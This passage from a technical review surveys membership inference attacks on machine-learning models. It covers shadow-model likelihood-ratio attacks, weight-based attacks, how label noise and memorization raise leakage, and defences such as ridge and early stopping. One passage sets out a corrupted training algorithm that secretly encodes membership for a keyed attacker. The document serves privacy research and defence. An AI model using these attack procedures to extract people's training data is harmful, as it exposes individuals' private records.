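A ridge penalty removes the exact equality. With the penalty of 0.09 in that example, each record has a leverage of about 0.1, so the error on a training example is about 90% of the error the fit would have made without it. Yeom and colleagues give a formula for how well an attacker can exploit such a difference when errors are Gaussian. If non-members' errors are typically ρ times as large as members' errors, the best test based on the size of the error has an advantage of

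erf(ρs) − erf(s), where s = √(ln ρ/(ρ² − 1)),

and erf(t/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls within t standard deviations of its mean. With ρ = 1/0.9, the advantage is only 0.05. That makes ridge look like a nearly complete defence, but the size of the error is a crude signal, and an attacker who can train similar models does far better.

### An attacker who does not know the label

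The attacker often doesn't have the label, because the label is what people need the model to predict. Tan and colleagues study an attacker who sees the input and the model's prediction, and who knows the number of training examples n, the training method and the data distribution, but not the label or the model's coefficients.

Tan and colleagues assume that the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d directions, and that the true coefficient vector is random with length about 1. The model is the minimum-norm fit to the first p input coordinates. At a training input, the prediction equals the label, so its variance is 1 + σ² for every p. At a new input, when d is much larger than p, the variance is about (1 + σ²)/(p/n − 1), which shrinks as p grows. For large p, the best test flags an input when the absolute value of the prediction exceeds a threshold. When d is much larger than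 p, their formula gives the following advantages, which don't depend on the noise variance.

| Parameters per training example, p/n | Variance at training inputs ÷ variance at new inputs | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.93 |

When p is between n and 2n, predictions vary more at new inputs than at training inputs, so the best test instead flags inputs with small predictions as training members.

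Tan and colleagues take the result as a reason to use fewer parameters when privacy matters. However, the models behind this result predict very badly. In one of their settings, with n = 100, d = p = 3,000 and σ² = 1, the expected squared error on new labels is 2.001, compared with 2 for predicting zero everywhere. The model has learned almost nothing that generalizes, so its predictions at new inputs are close to zero, and a large prediction reveals that an input was in the training data.

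They expect accurate overparameterized models to leak in a similar way, because such models reproduce the noise at their training points and suppress it elsewhere. The worked linear example supports this, since the exact fit's prediction typically differs from the true function by 0.32 at a training input and by 0.035 at a new one. An attacker who knew the true function would have an advantage of about 0.78 without seeing any labels. In practice, the attacker would have to estimate that function from other data, and the advantage would depend on how good the estimate was.

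This kind of attack can work even without label noise. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a hospital fits a curve through a patient's noiseless blood glucose readings, and an attacker tries to determine whether the patient had a reading at a particular time. The attacker's advantage grew with the number of frequency components in the curve.

#### Ridge can help this attacker

Tan and colleagues also found that a ridge penalty increases this attacker's advantage when p is much larger than n. The penalty shrinks predictions at both training and new inputs, but the attacker knows the training method and can correct for shrinkage common to both. His advantage depends on the ratio of the prediction variance at training inputs to that at new inputs. When d is much larger than p, this ratio rises from about p/n − 1 without a penalty to about p/n + 1 as the penalty grows without limit. At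 p/n = 10, the advantage rises from 0.48 to 0.52.

The increase is small and applies only to an attacker who doesn't have the label. Knowing the label already gives an attacker the maximum advantage of 1 against the exact fit, so ridge cannot make that attack stronger.

### Larger networks that stop earlier

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about large models. Tan and colleagues studied attacks on classifiers by an attacker who knows the label. Their tasks included shopping records, CIFAR-10 images and translation, and they varied each network's width and the number of passes over the training data.

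When training stopped at the best validation accuracy, wider networks had lower test error but a higher membership advantage. When training stopped once the attack reached a fixed advantage, wider networks stopped sooner but still had lower test error. When it stopped at a fixed test error, wider networks had a lower membership advantage. A wide network apparently learns the general pattern faster than it memorizes individual examples, so stopping early reduces leakage more than it reduces accuracy.

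The same pattern appeared in their calculations for logistic regression with a few strong directions and many weak ones, much like the worked linear example. They proved that the model's output at a training example is, in the limit, the value z that minimizes

c ℓ(yᵢ, z) + ½(z − z₋ᵢ)²,

where z₋ᵢ is the output of a model trained without the example, ℓ is the loss and c is a positive constant that depends on the data and the penalty. Training on the example therefore pulls the output from z₋ᵢ towards the label. With squared loss this reduces to the leverage formula for ridge regression.

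They also proved that, for any fixed penalty, the advantage approaches 1 as p/n grows, even if the attacker only checks whether the loss is below a constant. A larger model therefore needs a stronger penalty to be more private. This agrees with the 2022 paper's warning about extra parameters, which were added there without a stronger penalty. The benefit also comes from stopping before the network has fitted every label, so an interpolator does not get it.

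Test accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Tan and colleagues' networks, the membership inference advantage kept rising after test error had levelled off, because the loss kept falling faster on training examples than on new ones.

### Identifying a few members with confidence

A membership inference attack's average accuracy over all records can hide serious leaks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. The first always determines correctly whether each of a known 0.1% of users was in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first meaningfully violates anyone's privacy.

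This happens with real attacks too. Carlini and colleagues applied a loss threshold to a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, and the attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. It was always right that the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members. But among the 1% with the lowest loss, which it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time, because many images are so easy that a network has a low loss on them without having seen them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) likewise notes that most attacks without calibration cannot tell an easy non-member from a hard member.

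Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate is then the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000.

#### The likelihood-ratio attack

To do well by this measure, an attack has to judge each record against what is normal for that record. Carlini and colleagues' attack does so in four steps:

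1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random samples of similar data. Include the record in half of the samples.
2. Find the probability u that each shadow model gives to the record's label, and convert it to log(u/(1 − u)). The converted values are roughly Gaussian.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it.
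4. Query the target model and divide the first density by the second at the value it gives. Flag the record if this ratio is above a threshold.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same value finds more members at the same false-positive rate if the two densities are correct. The table compares this attack with one that uses a single loss threshold, based on measurements by Carlini and colleagues.

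| Training data | Accuracy, loss threshold | Members found at 0.1% false positives, loss threshold | Accuracy, likelihood ratio | Members found at 0.1% false positives, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (encyclopedia text) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

The image networks had 100% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the attack is only about four percentage points more accurate than the loss threshold, but it finds a twelfth of all members with few false positives. If half of the candidate records are members, a flagged CIFAR-10 record has about a 99% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, this falls to about 46%, so the attacker would need a lower false-positive rate to be confident.

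The likelihood-ratio attack's main drawback is the computation it requires. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets and found that the attack deteriorated quickly with fewer than 64. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) derive a test that needs less computation and matches or outperforms the likelihood-ratio attack. They also note that the European Data Protection Board cites membership inference in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous. Such attacks may therefore affect how regulators treat a model.

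#### Accuracy can make the attack more certain

In the running example, an attacker who can see that a label is wrong, for instance because the record is a photograph, can use the same idea without shadow models. He ignores correctly labelled records and flags a mislabelled one as a member if the model reproduces the wrong label. The table assumes that half of the candidates are members.

| Rule and test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
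|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour, all matching labels | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| One nearest neighbour, matching wrong labels only | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Amended five-neighbour rule, all matching labels | 100% | 89% | 53% |
| Amended five-neighbour rule, matching wrong labels only | 10% | 0.09% | 99% |

The amended five-neighbour rule is more accurate on new inputs, and the simplest test has a lower average advantage against it, 0.107 instead of 0.18. But an attacker can be more certain that its mislabelled members were in the training set, because they have higher memorization scores. In the limit of benign overfitting, the attacker finds every mislabelled member, a fraction η of the training set, with a false-positive rate that approaches zero.

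Calibration also undoes much of the protection that ridge seemed to give in the linear example. At a typical input, predictions from ridge fits trained on different samples vary by only about 0.01. Adding the record to the training set moves the prediction about 0.03 towards its label. An attacker with enough shadow models knows what the prediction would be without the record and can often detect the shift. His advantage is about 0.7, compared with 0.05 when he uses only the size of the error.

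### Mislabelled and unusual training examples

Trained networks also expose mislabelled examples more than other examples. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and trained shadow models with and without each image. They measured the separation between the two distributions of model outputs, relative to their spread. The separation was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, somewhat larger for correctly labelled images from another collection, larger again for CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 test images with random labels.

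This ordering makes sense if exposure depends on how unlikely the label would be without the example. A network is usually confident about the right class of a CIFAR-10 image, so it would give a wrong label a low probability if it hadn't trained on that example. It would be less confident about an image from a class otherwise absent from the training data, so even a random label would get a higher probability.

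#### A benchmark with 10% wrong labels

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of label noise on a whole training set in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the original labels and again with 10% of them corrupted at random. The attacks could use true membership labels to choose their thresholds, so the results are an auditor's best case.

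| Measurement | Original labels | 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Test accuracy | 62.3% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy of the best attack | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Members that attack finds at 0.1% false positives | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Non-members it rules out at 0.1% missed members | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Both networks fit almost every label, but the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 37.6 to 50.5 percentage points. This increase would raise the simplest test's accuracy from 68.8% to 75.3%. The best attack's accuracy rose by a similar amount, so the larger gap could account for the whole increase. With half of the labels corrupted, the network had 99.95% training accuracy but only 14% test accuracy, and it was even more vulnerable.

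The share of members found at 0.1% false positives barely changed, which seems to conflict with Carlini and colleagues' finding that mislabelled images are the easiest to detect. But the benchmark averages over all members and does not report the corrupted ones separately. Chen and colleagues also trained only five shadow models for the attacks that needed them, and their version of the likelihood-ratio attack found only 2.5% of members with the original labels and 3.3% with the corrupted ones. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that fitting label noise makes attacks more accurate on average, but weak evidence about the most exposed records.

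#### Outliers in more accurate networks

Correctly labelled examples can be exposed too. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) looked for training images that remain exposed in networks that generalize well. On CIFAR-10, a weight penalty and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised a network's test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%, but reduced the advantage of a loss-based attack only from 0.22 to 0.15.

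Most of the member images that the attack could flag at a false-positive rate of 1% lay at the edges of their class clusters on a two-dimensional map of the network's features. They included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. Heat maps suggested that the network often relied on incidental details such as the net.

Khalil and colleagues call this network "non-overfitted", but it fits 99.85% of its training labels. Its gap is 8 percentage points, so the simplest test alone has an advantage of 0.08. The evidence about outliers is mostly visual and doesn't show what share of all outliers is exposed, but it agrees with Carlini and colleagues' experiment. An unusual image with a correct label and an ordinary image with a wrong one both have labels that a network would probably not predict if it had not trained on them.

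### A small gap does not guarantee privacy

A large gap between training and test error always gives an attacker an advantage, but an attacker can still identify some training records when the gap is small. Suppose noise flips only one label in 1,000 in the running example. The amended five-neighbour rule then fits about ten wrong labels among 10,000, and its test error exceeds its training error by only 0.1 percentage points. But if one of those ten records had not been in the training set, the vote would have predicted its wrong label with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. An attacker who holds one of these records can therefore be almost certain that it was in the training set, even though the average advantage over all records is only 0.001.

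Yeom and colleagues prove a more extreme version in which the training algorithm is secretly designed to help the attacker. For each training input, the algorithm uses a secret key to generate a random-looking input and a random label, and adds this pair to the training data. The attacker, who has the same key, checks a record by generating its pair and seeing whether the model gives the expected label. With three keys and ten classes, a non-member passes all three checks by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs because they almost never coincide with the secret ones.

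In experiments with convolutional networks, this attack reached an advantage of at least 0.9 on MNIST, where the gap was below 0.02 for the larger networks. It reduced accuracy on MNIST by only 1.4 percentage points. The construction requires a corrupt training algorithm, so it proves that this kind of leakage is possible but does not measure how often it occurs in honest training.

Honest training also weakens the link between the gap and leakage. Carlini and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 networks with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In Khalil and colleagues' tests, label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full confidence in each label, widened the gap only from 12.1 to 13.5 percentage points but raised the attacker's advantage from 0.22 to 0.37.

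#### Members in the model's weights

An attacker who can download a model may be able to identify its training data without using its predictions. For a minimum-norm linear fit, the coefficient vector ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by some number. If the attacker has a pool of candidates that includes the whole training set, and no candidate is a linear combination of the others, he can solve for the multipliers, and every non-member gets exactly zero. He needs neither labels nor label noise. A ridge penalty gives no protection against this attack, because a ridge fit is also a weighted sum of its training inputs.

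*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks. For certain ReLU networks that classify every training example correctly, continued training provably moves the weights towards a sum of gradients, one for each training example near the boundary between classes, each scaled by a multiplier. The attack looks for multipliers that reconstruct the weights from the candidates' gradients, and flags the candidates with the largest multipliers as likely training examples. Training examples far from the boundary should get multipliers near zero, so the attack can miss them.

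Golbari and colleagues designed their attack for candidate pools that contain the whole training set, but it remained competitive when the pool held only 10% of that set. It needs no shadow models, which is an advantage because attacks that use them became much weaker when the attacker did not know the training settings, the source of the non-members or the share of members in the pool. Carlini and colleagues found a smaller drop when the attacker was wrong only about the architecture. In one case, the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 5% to 4%.

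### Language models and fine-tuning

Language models usually do not fit their pretraining data exactly. They are trained on most passages only once or a few times, and text is too unpredictable for them to reproduce every next word. The guarantee that an attacker has an advantage of at least η therefore does not apply, and any leak depends on how much training on a passage so few times changes the model's loss on it.

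Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the likelihood-ratio attack to GPT-2 models that they trained with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used more than 20 billion tokens of web text for the shadow models. The attack succeeded, but in practical settings a random member scored higher than a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a likelihood-ratio test, this means the membership advantage is below 0.4.

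Hayes and colleagues warn that attacks without shadow models, which need less compute, have close to arbitrary success on language models. A failed attack of that kind is therefore weak evidence that a model is private. The study also does not test models close to the size of today's leading ones.

Training a language model repeatedly on the same data brings it closer to an exact fit. For the WikiText result in the table above, Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes on about half a million sentences. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found 0.09% of members, which is 90 times as many as guessing would find but far fewer than the 11.2% it found for CIFAR-100.

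Fine-tuning does not always expose more about the training data than training from scratch. In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. It fitted 99.99% of its new training labels, but the best attack was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network trained from scratch. They attribute this to the smaller updates in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network also had a test accuracy of 81%, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was only half that of the network trained from scratch.

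No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how membership advantage grows with each pass of fine-tuning on a language model. The closest evidence is Che and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets, in which repetition within the fine-tuning text greatly increased memorization.

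## When accuracy requires memorizing training examples

A learning algorithm often cannot distinguish the training labels it can safely ignore from those it needs, and ignoring the wrong ones reduces its accuracy on rare kinds of input. This is the main objection to leaving some labels unfitted, a remedy meant to make a model harder to attack and less likely to reveal its training data. Feldman proved a theorem formalizing this objection in 2019.

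There is much better evidence that an accurate model must memorize some training examples than that it must fit all of them exactly or that memorizing noise is useful. Discussions of the theorem often treat these three claims as one.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as bird species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. His argument has four premises:

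- A substantial share of inputs come from subgroups that each make up about 1/n of the data, so many subgroups appear only once in the training set.
- The learner does not know how common any particular subgroup is.
- The labels of other subgroups say little about a subgroup's own label, so the learner can only guess until it sees an example.
- A prediction at a training example carries over to the rest of its subgroup. Feldman calls this coupling.

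A singleton is a training example that is the only one from its subgroup. This example adapts one of Feldman's to n = 10,000 training examples and two equally likely classes. Half of all inputs come from 5,000 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million outlier subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million.

| Type of subgroup | Expected singletons | Error added by guessing on all of them |
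|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | about 1,840 | 9.2 percentage points |
| Outlier | about 5,000 | 0.0025 percentage points |

The best learner has an error of about 34%, because it has to guess on subgroups it has never seen. If it also guesses on the singletons' subgroups, its error rises to about 43%, almost entirely because of the uncommon subgroups. It could ignore the 5,000 outliers with almost no increase in error if it knew which they were, but it can't tell from a single example how common a subgroup is, so it does best to fit all the singletons.

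For the general bound, let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that this subgroup appears exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so by Bayes' rule the expected frequency of a singleton's subgroup is

T = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Predicting the wrong class for a subgroup costs as much accuracy as the subgroup's frequency. With correct labels and full coupling, every learning algorithm therefore satisfies

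expected error ≥ best possible error + T × expected number of singletons it does not fit.

Subgroups with two or more training examples add similar terms. In the example, T is about 0.27/n. Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case, the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, T is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten classes, a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

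#### When the cost is small

Failing to memorize singletons noticeably reduces accuracy only when some subgroups have frequencies near 1/n. With ten times as much data in the two-frequency example, each uncommon subgroup appears about ten times, and only about two of these subgroups appear exactly once. Nearly all of the roughly 50,000 singletons are now outliers, and guessing on every singleton adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the error. A Zipf distribution has subgroups at many frequencies, so as n grows, 1/n reaches the frequencies of rarer subgroups, until it falls well below that of the rarest.

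Limiting memorization also raises error more for some groups of people or images than for others. Feldman considers two groups, each with ten classes and 5,000 subgroups of its own, and a learner whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5. The error rises by at least 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 training examples and by at least 3.5 points for one with 10,000. His bound gives the same increases for label privacy at ε of about 1.8.

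Coupling is easy to justify for the nearest-neighbour rule when subgroups are well separated. Feldman also proves that it holds for large-margin linear classifiers if the inputs have roughly n² dimensions and different subgroups are nearly at right angles. He argues by analogy for neural networks, because their last layers behave somewhat like both methods. When coupling is weaker, leaving a label unfitted reduces accuracy proportionally less.

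### Removing memorized images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image networks in 2020. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images were removed at random. The memorized images were therefore slightly more useful than average.

In a more selective test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly helped the network classify a test image, then removed the training images in those pairs. Average accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all the overall loss. Each removed image seems to matter mainly for one or two similar test images, as the theory predicts.

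Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were collected. The strongest effects nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sources.

The experiments remove images entirely instead of keeping them in training without fitting their labels. A network may still learn useful features from an image whose label it doesn't fit. The experiments therefore show that memorized images are valuable as training data, but not how much of that value comes from fitting them exactly.

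An earlier experiment by Arpit and colleagues (2017) seemed to contradict the theory. Several regularization methods made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real labels. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must have memorized many labels. The two methods that held training accuracy to about 97% did show a link between fitting random labels and test accuracy.

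Later work has extended the theory, but how much memorization helps in practice remains largely unsettled. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) studied the question in language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that not every memorized example significantly affects a test example. Becker and colleagues' mixed results also suggest that the net effect depends on the dataset and the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

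### Retaining irrelevant details of the inputs

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which may carry only one bit each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate model must also retain much of the inputs, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each input is a list of d bits, and the learner must identify the cluster it came from. Each cluster fixes a small, unknown set of the bits, and the rest are uniformly random. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters with one training example each, d = 10,000, and each cluster fixes about 600 bits. A new input agrees with the stored example from its own cluster on about 5,300 bits. It agrees with a typical example from another cluster on about 5,000 bits, and with the closest of those 999 examples on about 5,160. Comparing the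 input with each whole stored example and choosing the closest therefore nearly always identifies the right cluster.

If the learner keeps only 1,000 bits of each example, the right cluster matches on about 530 of them, but the closest wrong cluster matches on about 550. The learner can't keep just the 600 useful bits, because one example does not show which they are. It has to store nearly all of each example, and about 94% of what it stores is random detail.

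Brown and colleagues prove that a learner cannot avoid this by using a cleverer encoding. They measure how much someone who already knows the exact data distribution could learn about the training set from the model, so general knowledge about the clusters does not count. For some tasks with many singletons, every learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must retain on the order of nd bits, a constant fraction of the whole training set, whatever its model class or training algorithm. In a second task, which resembles predicting the next word of a text, near-optimal learners must encode a large subset of the examples almost completely.

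The theorem does not establish whether an outsider can extract these bits, but in experiments by Brown and colleagues on synthetic cluster data, an attacker who could only query logistic regression models and neural networks recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of singleton examples. Brown and colleagues point out that the examples a learner must memorize here are also the most sensitive, since they are unique records from small subgroups.

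The proofs assume that subgroups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. The results also depend on singletons, which are subgroups that appear exactly once in the training data. If there are as many training examples as equally common subgroups, about 37% of the subgroups are singletons. Once the number of examples exceeds the number of subgroups by a logarithmic factor, almost certainly none are.

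#### How the requirement falls with more examples

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) removes the dependence on singletons. The learner sees j examples from one cluster and has to distinguish new members of that cluster from background inputs. In the Gaussian version, the cluster has a random centre, and each coordinate of an example is weakly correlated with the centre, with correlation of order d^(−1/4). At this correlation, one example is just enough for an accurate classifier.

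The lower bound comes from how little the training examples have in common with a new member of the cluster:

1. An accurate model must carry at least a constant amount of information about a new member, or it could not recognize one.
2. The model learns about new members only through the training examples. Because the correlation is weak, at most a fraction of order j/d of what it retains about those examples can also be information about a new member.
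3. The model must therefore retain of order d/j bits about the training examples.
4. Some of those bits describe the cluster's centre, which is legitimate knowledge. Subtracting them still leaves of order d/j bits about the particular examples.

With one example, the model must retain on the order of d bits. With ten, it needs about a tenth as many, because averaging the examples cancels some of their random detail and makes each retained coordinate more informative. With j examples, a simple linear classifier that uses only about d/j coordinates of their average nearly attains this bound, for j up to the order of √d.

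How fast the requirement falls depends on the task. In a version with binary inputs, it also falls as d/j at first, then drops to nearly zero once j exceeds about √d log d, because a majority vote on each coordinate recovers the centre. In Brown and colleagues' cluster task, it falls much faster, as d/2^(2j), for j up to a small multiple of log d, because the learner can discard any coordinate on which two examples disagree, and this quickly eliminates the random ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, going from one example to four cuts the requirement to a quarter in the Gaussian task and to 1/64 in the cluster task.

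These bounds add up across a long-tailed mixture, and rarer clusters require more memorization per example. Feldman and colleagues show that an accurate model of Gaussian clusters must still retain on the order of nd bits, up to logarithmic factors, when there is enough data to eliminate singletons but only a logarithmic number of examples per cluster. More data reduces the need to memorize, but some tasks require a lot of it.

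### Linear regression below the noise floor

There can be reason to fit training data closely even without a long tail. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) studies linear regression with d/n fixed above 1 as both grow. In the simplest case, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and the true coefficient vector is random with length about 1.

The best predictor is a ridge fit with penalty σ²d/n. Along a direction in which the training inputs have strength s, the labels have variance s + σ², of which s is signal and σ² is noise. The ridge fit keeps a share s/(s + σ²) of the labels' component in that direction and leaves the rest as a residual, which adds σ⁴/(s + σ²) to the training error. The average training error is therefore of order σ⁴, far below the noise variance σ² when σ is small.

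Cheng and colleagues prove that any linear method with a training error above a constant times σ⁴ predicts worse than this, by an amount at least proportional to its training error. If the noise and coefficients are Gaussian, the result extends to essentially every method. The table uses their formulas to give the excess standard risk of three fits at σ² = 0.1.

| d/n | Training error of the best ridge fit | Best ridge fit | Minimum-norm exact fit | Best fit with training error at the noise floor |
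|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.574 | 0.600 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.787 |

The best ridge fit has a training error of at most about a seventh of the noise floor, but it does not interpolate. The exact fit does better than stopping at the noise floor at d/n = 4 and worse at d/n = 2. With d/n fixed, it does better in both cases when σ² is small enough, because its disadvantage against ridge shrinks as σ⁴. The differences are small here because most of the risk comes from directions that the training inputs do not span.

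The lower bound becomes uninformative when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as they do when overfitting a linear model is benign. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks such as ImageNet have little label noise, partly because their creators often excluded images that annotators disagreed on. Fitting the training data closely may therefore look safer on benchmarks than it would be on noisier data.

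### Exact fits and wrong labels

The table shows how far each result supports the three claims.

| Result | Some memorization is needed | Exact interpolation is needed | Memorizing noise is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's theorem | yes, with a long tail | only without noise, and when inputs repeat exactly | no, but it can be unavoidable |
| Feldman and Zhang's removals | partial support | not tested | not tested |
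| Brown and colleagues | yes, with many singletons | no | no, but a model must retain irrelevant input details |
| Feldman and colleagues | yes, less with more examples per cluster | no | no, but a model must retain irrelevant input details |
| Cheng and colleagues | yes, as a training error far below the noise floor | no, since ridge does better | no, the noise comes with the signal |

Exact fitting is optimal in Feldman's basic model, where labels are correct and each subgroup is a single point that recurs. With continuous inputs, predictions at the training points alone barely affect accuracy, as with the amended five-neighbour rule. A nearest-neighbour rule could return the opposite of the stored label at every training input, fitting none of them, and be just as accurate on new inputs. In the long tail, accuracy requires a training example to influence predictions for similar inputs.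 The label-reversing rule would be no more private than the ordinary one, since anyone who knew about the reversal could still tell which examples were in the training set.

Wrong labels reduce accuracy even when fitting them is the best policy. Suppose noise flips a tenth of the labels in the two-frequency example. About 680 of the singletons are then mislabelled, including about 180 from uncommon subgroups. Fitting those 180 makes the learner wrong on 1.8% of new inputs, and correcting the labels would remove this error. Guessing on every singleton's subgroup instead would raise its error by 7.4 percentage points, so the learner should still fit every singleton.

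This reasoning applies only when the learner has no better evidence of the right class than the recorded label. If a subgroup has 20 training examples and two have the wrong label, the other 18 reveal the right class, so fitting the two errors doesn't help and may do harm. Most of the wrong labels in the running example are like this, with many correctly labelled neighbours. The long-tail argument gives no reason to fit them, and fitting them exposes the most inputs to attack. Human errors are more common on rare images, where the learner has fewer neighbours to check the labels against.

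## Methods that stop short of an exact fit

Several common training methods do not fit the training data exactly. Ridge regularization, for example, leaves a small error on every label, while filtering out suspect labels leaves a few of them completely unfitted. How much accuracy a method loses, and whether it reduces adversarial risk, membership leakage or both, depends largely on what it leaves unfitted.

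### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every label. Gradient descent tends to fit patterns shared by many examples before it fits the peculiarities of single examples, so the labels left unfitted are mostly wrong labels and the labels of rare examples. Failing to fit the rare examples lowers accuracy on similar inputs.

In the worked linear example, the 1,000 training inputs vary about 100 times as strongly along the signal direction as along each direction that absorbs noise, so gradient descent learns the signal about 100 times as fast. Suppose training stops when the fit has absorbed a tenth of each label error. The table compares this fit with the exact fit and the ridge fit. The last column gives results for an attacker who knows the label and can train many shadow models.

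| Fit | Excess standard risk | Attack term | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0012 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Stopped early | 0.0002 | 0.27 | about 0.7 |
| Ridge penalty of 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.23 | about 0.7 |

Both methods remove about nine-tenths of the attack term but only about three-tenths of the membership advantage. The attack term depends on the square of the fitted noise, so a model that fits a tenth of the noise keeps a hundredth of the noise's contribution to that term. The membership attacker just has to detect how far a record shifts its own prediction, a shift that shrinks only in proportion to the fitted noise.

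Sanyal and colleagues found that stopping training early also made their networks harder to attack. Tan and colleagues found that protecting privacy requires stopping sooner than one would for accuracy alone.

However, a short training run can overshoot the labels, and then it gives no such protection. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study linear regression without label noise, where the inputs have one strong direction and many weak ones. Suppose the strong direction has variance 100, each of 1,000 weak directions has variance 1, and there is a single training example with label 1. In an exact fit, most of the prediction at the training input comes from the weak directions, and the test error is 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A single gradient step ten times as large as the one that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.09, but it predicts 10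 at the training input.

That better predictor is ten times as sensitive to changes along the weak directions, which don't affect the correct answer. It also reveals its training example, because predictions at new inputs are typically around 1. Ranade and Sahai prove that even with more examples, there is a range of sample sizes in which every accurate predictor built from the training inputs fits the training data worse than predicting zero would. One pass of gradient descent with a large step size finds such a predictor.

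### Ridge regularization and weight decay

Weight decay is a ridge penalty on a network's weights. For linear fits, a penalty lowers adversarial risk by shortening the coefficient vector. Under Hao and Zhang's conditions, however, no penalty both keeps that risk bounded and matches the exact fit's accuracy.

For networks, the best recent evidence concerns privacy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) used the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models to compare baseline networks with networks that had twice the weight decay and added dropout. In the second group, the image networks also trained on more heavily altered copies of the images. Each cell gives the baseline result first.

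| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 98.8% | 93.6% → 94.1% | 10.3% → 2.7% |
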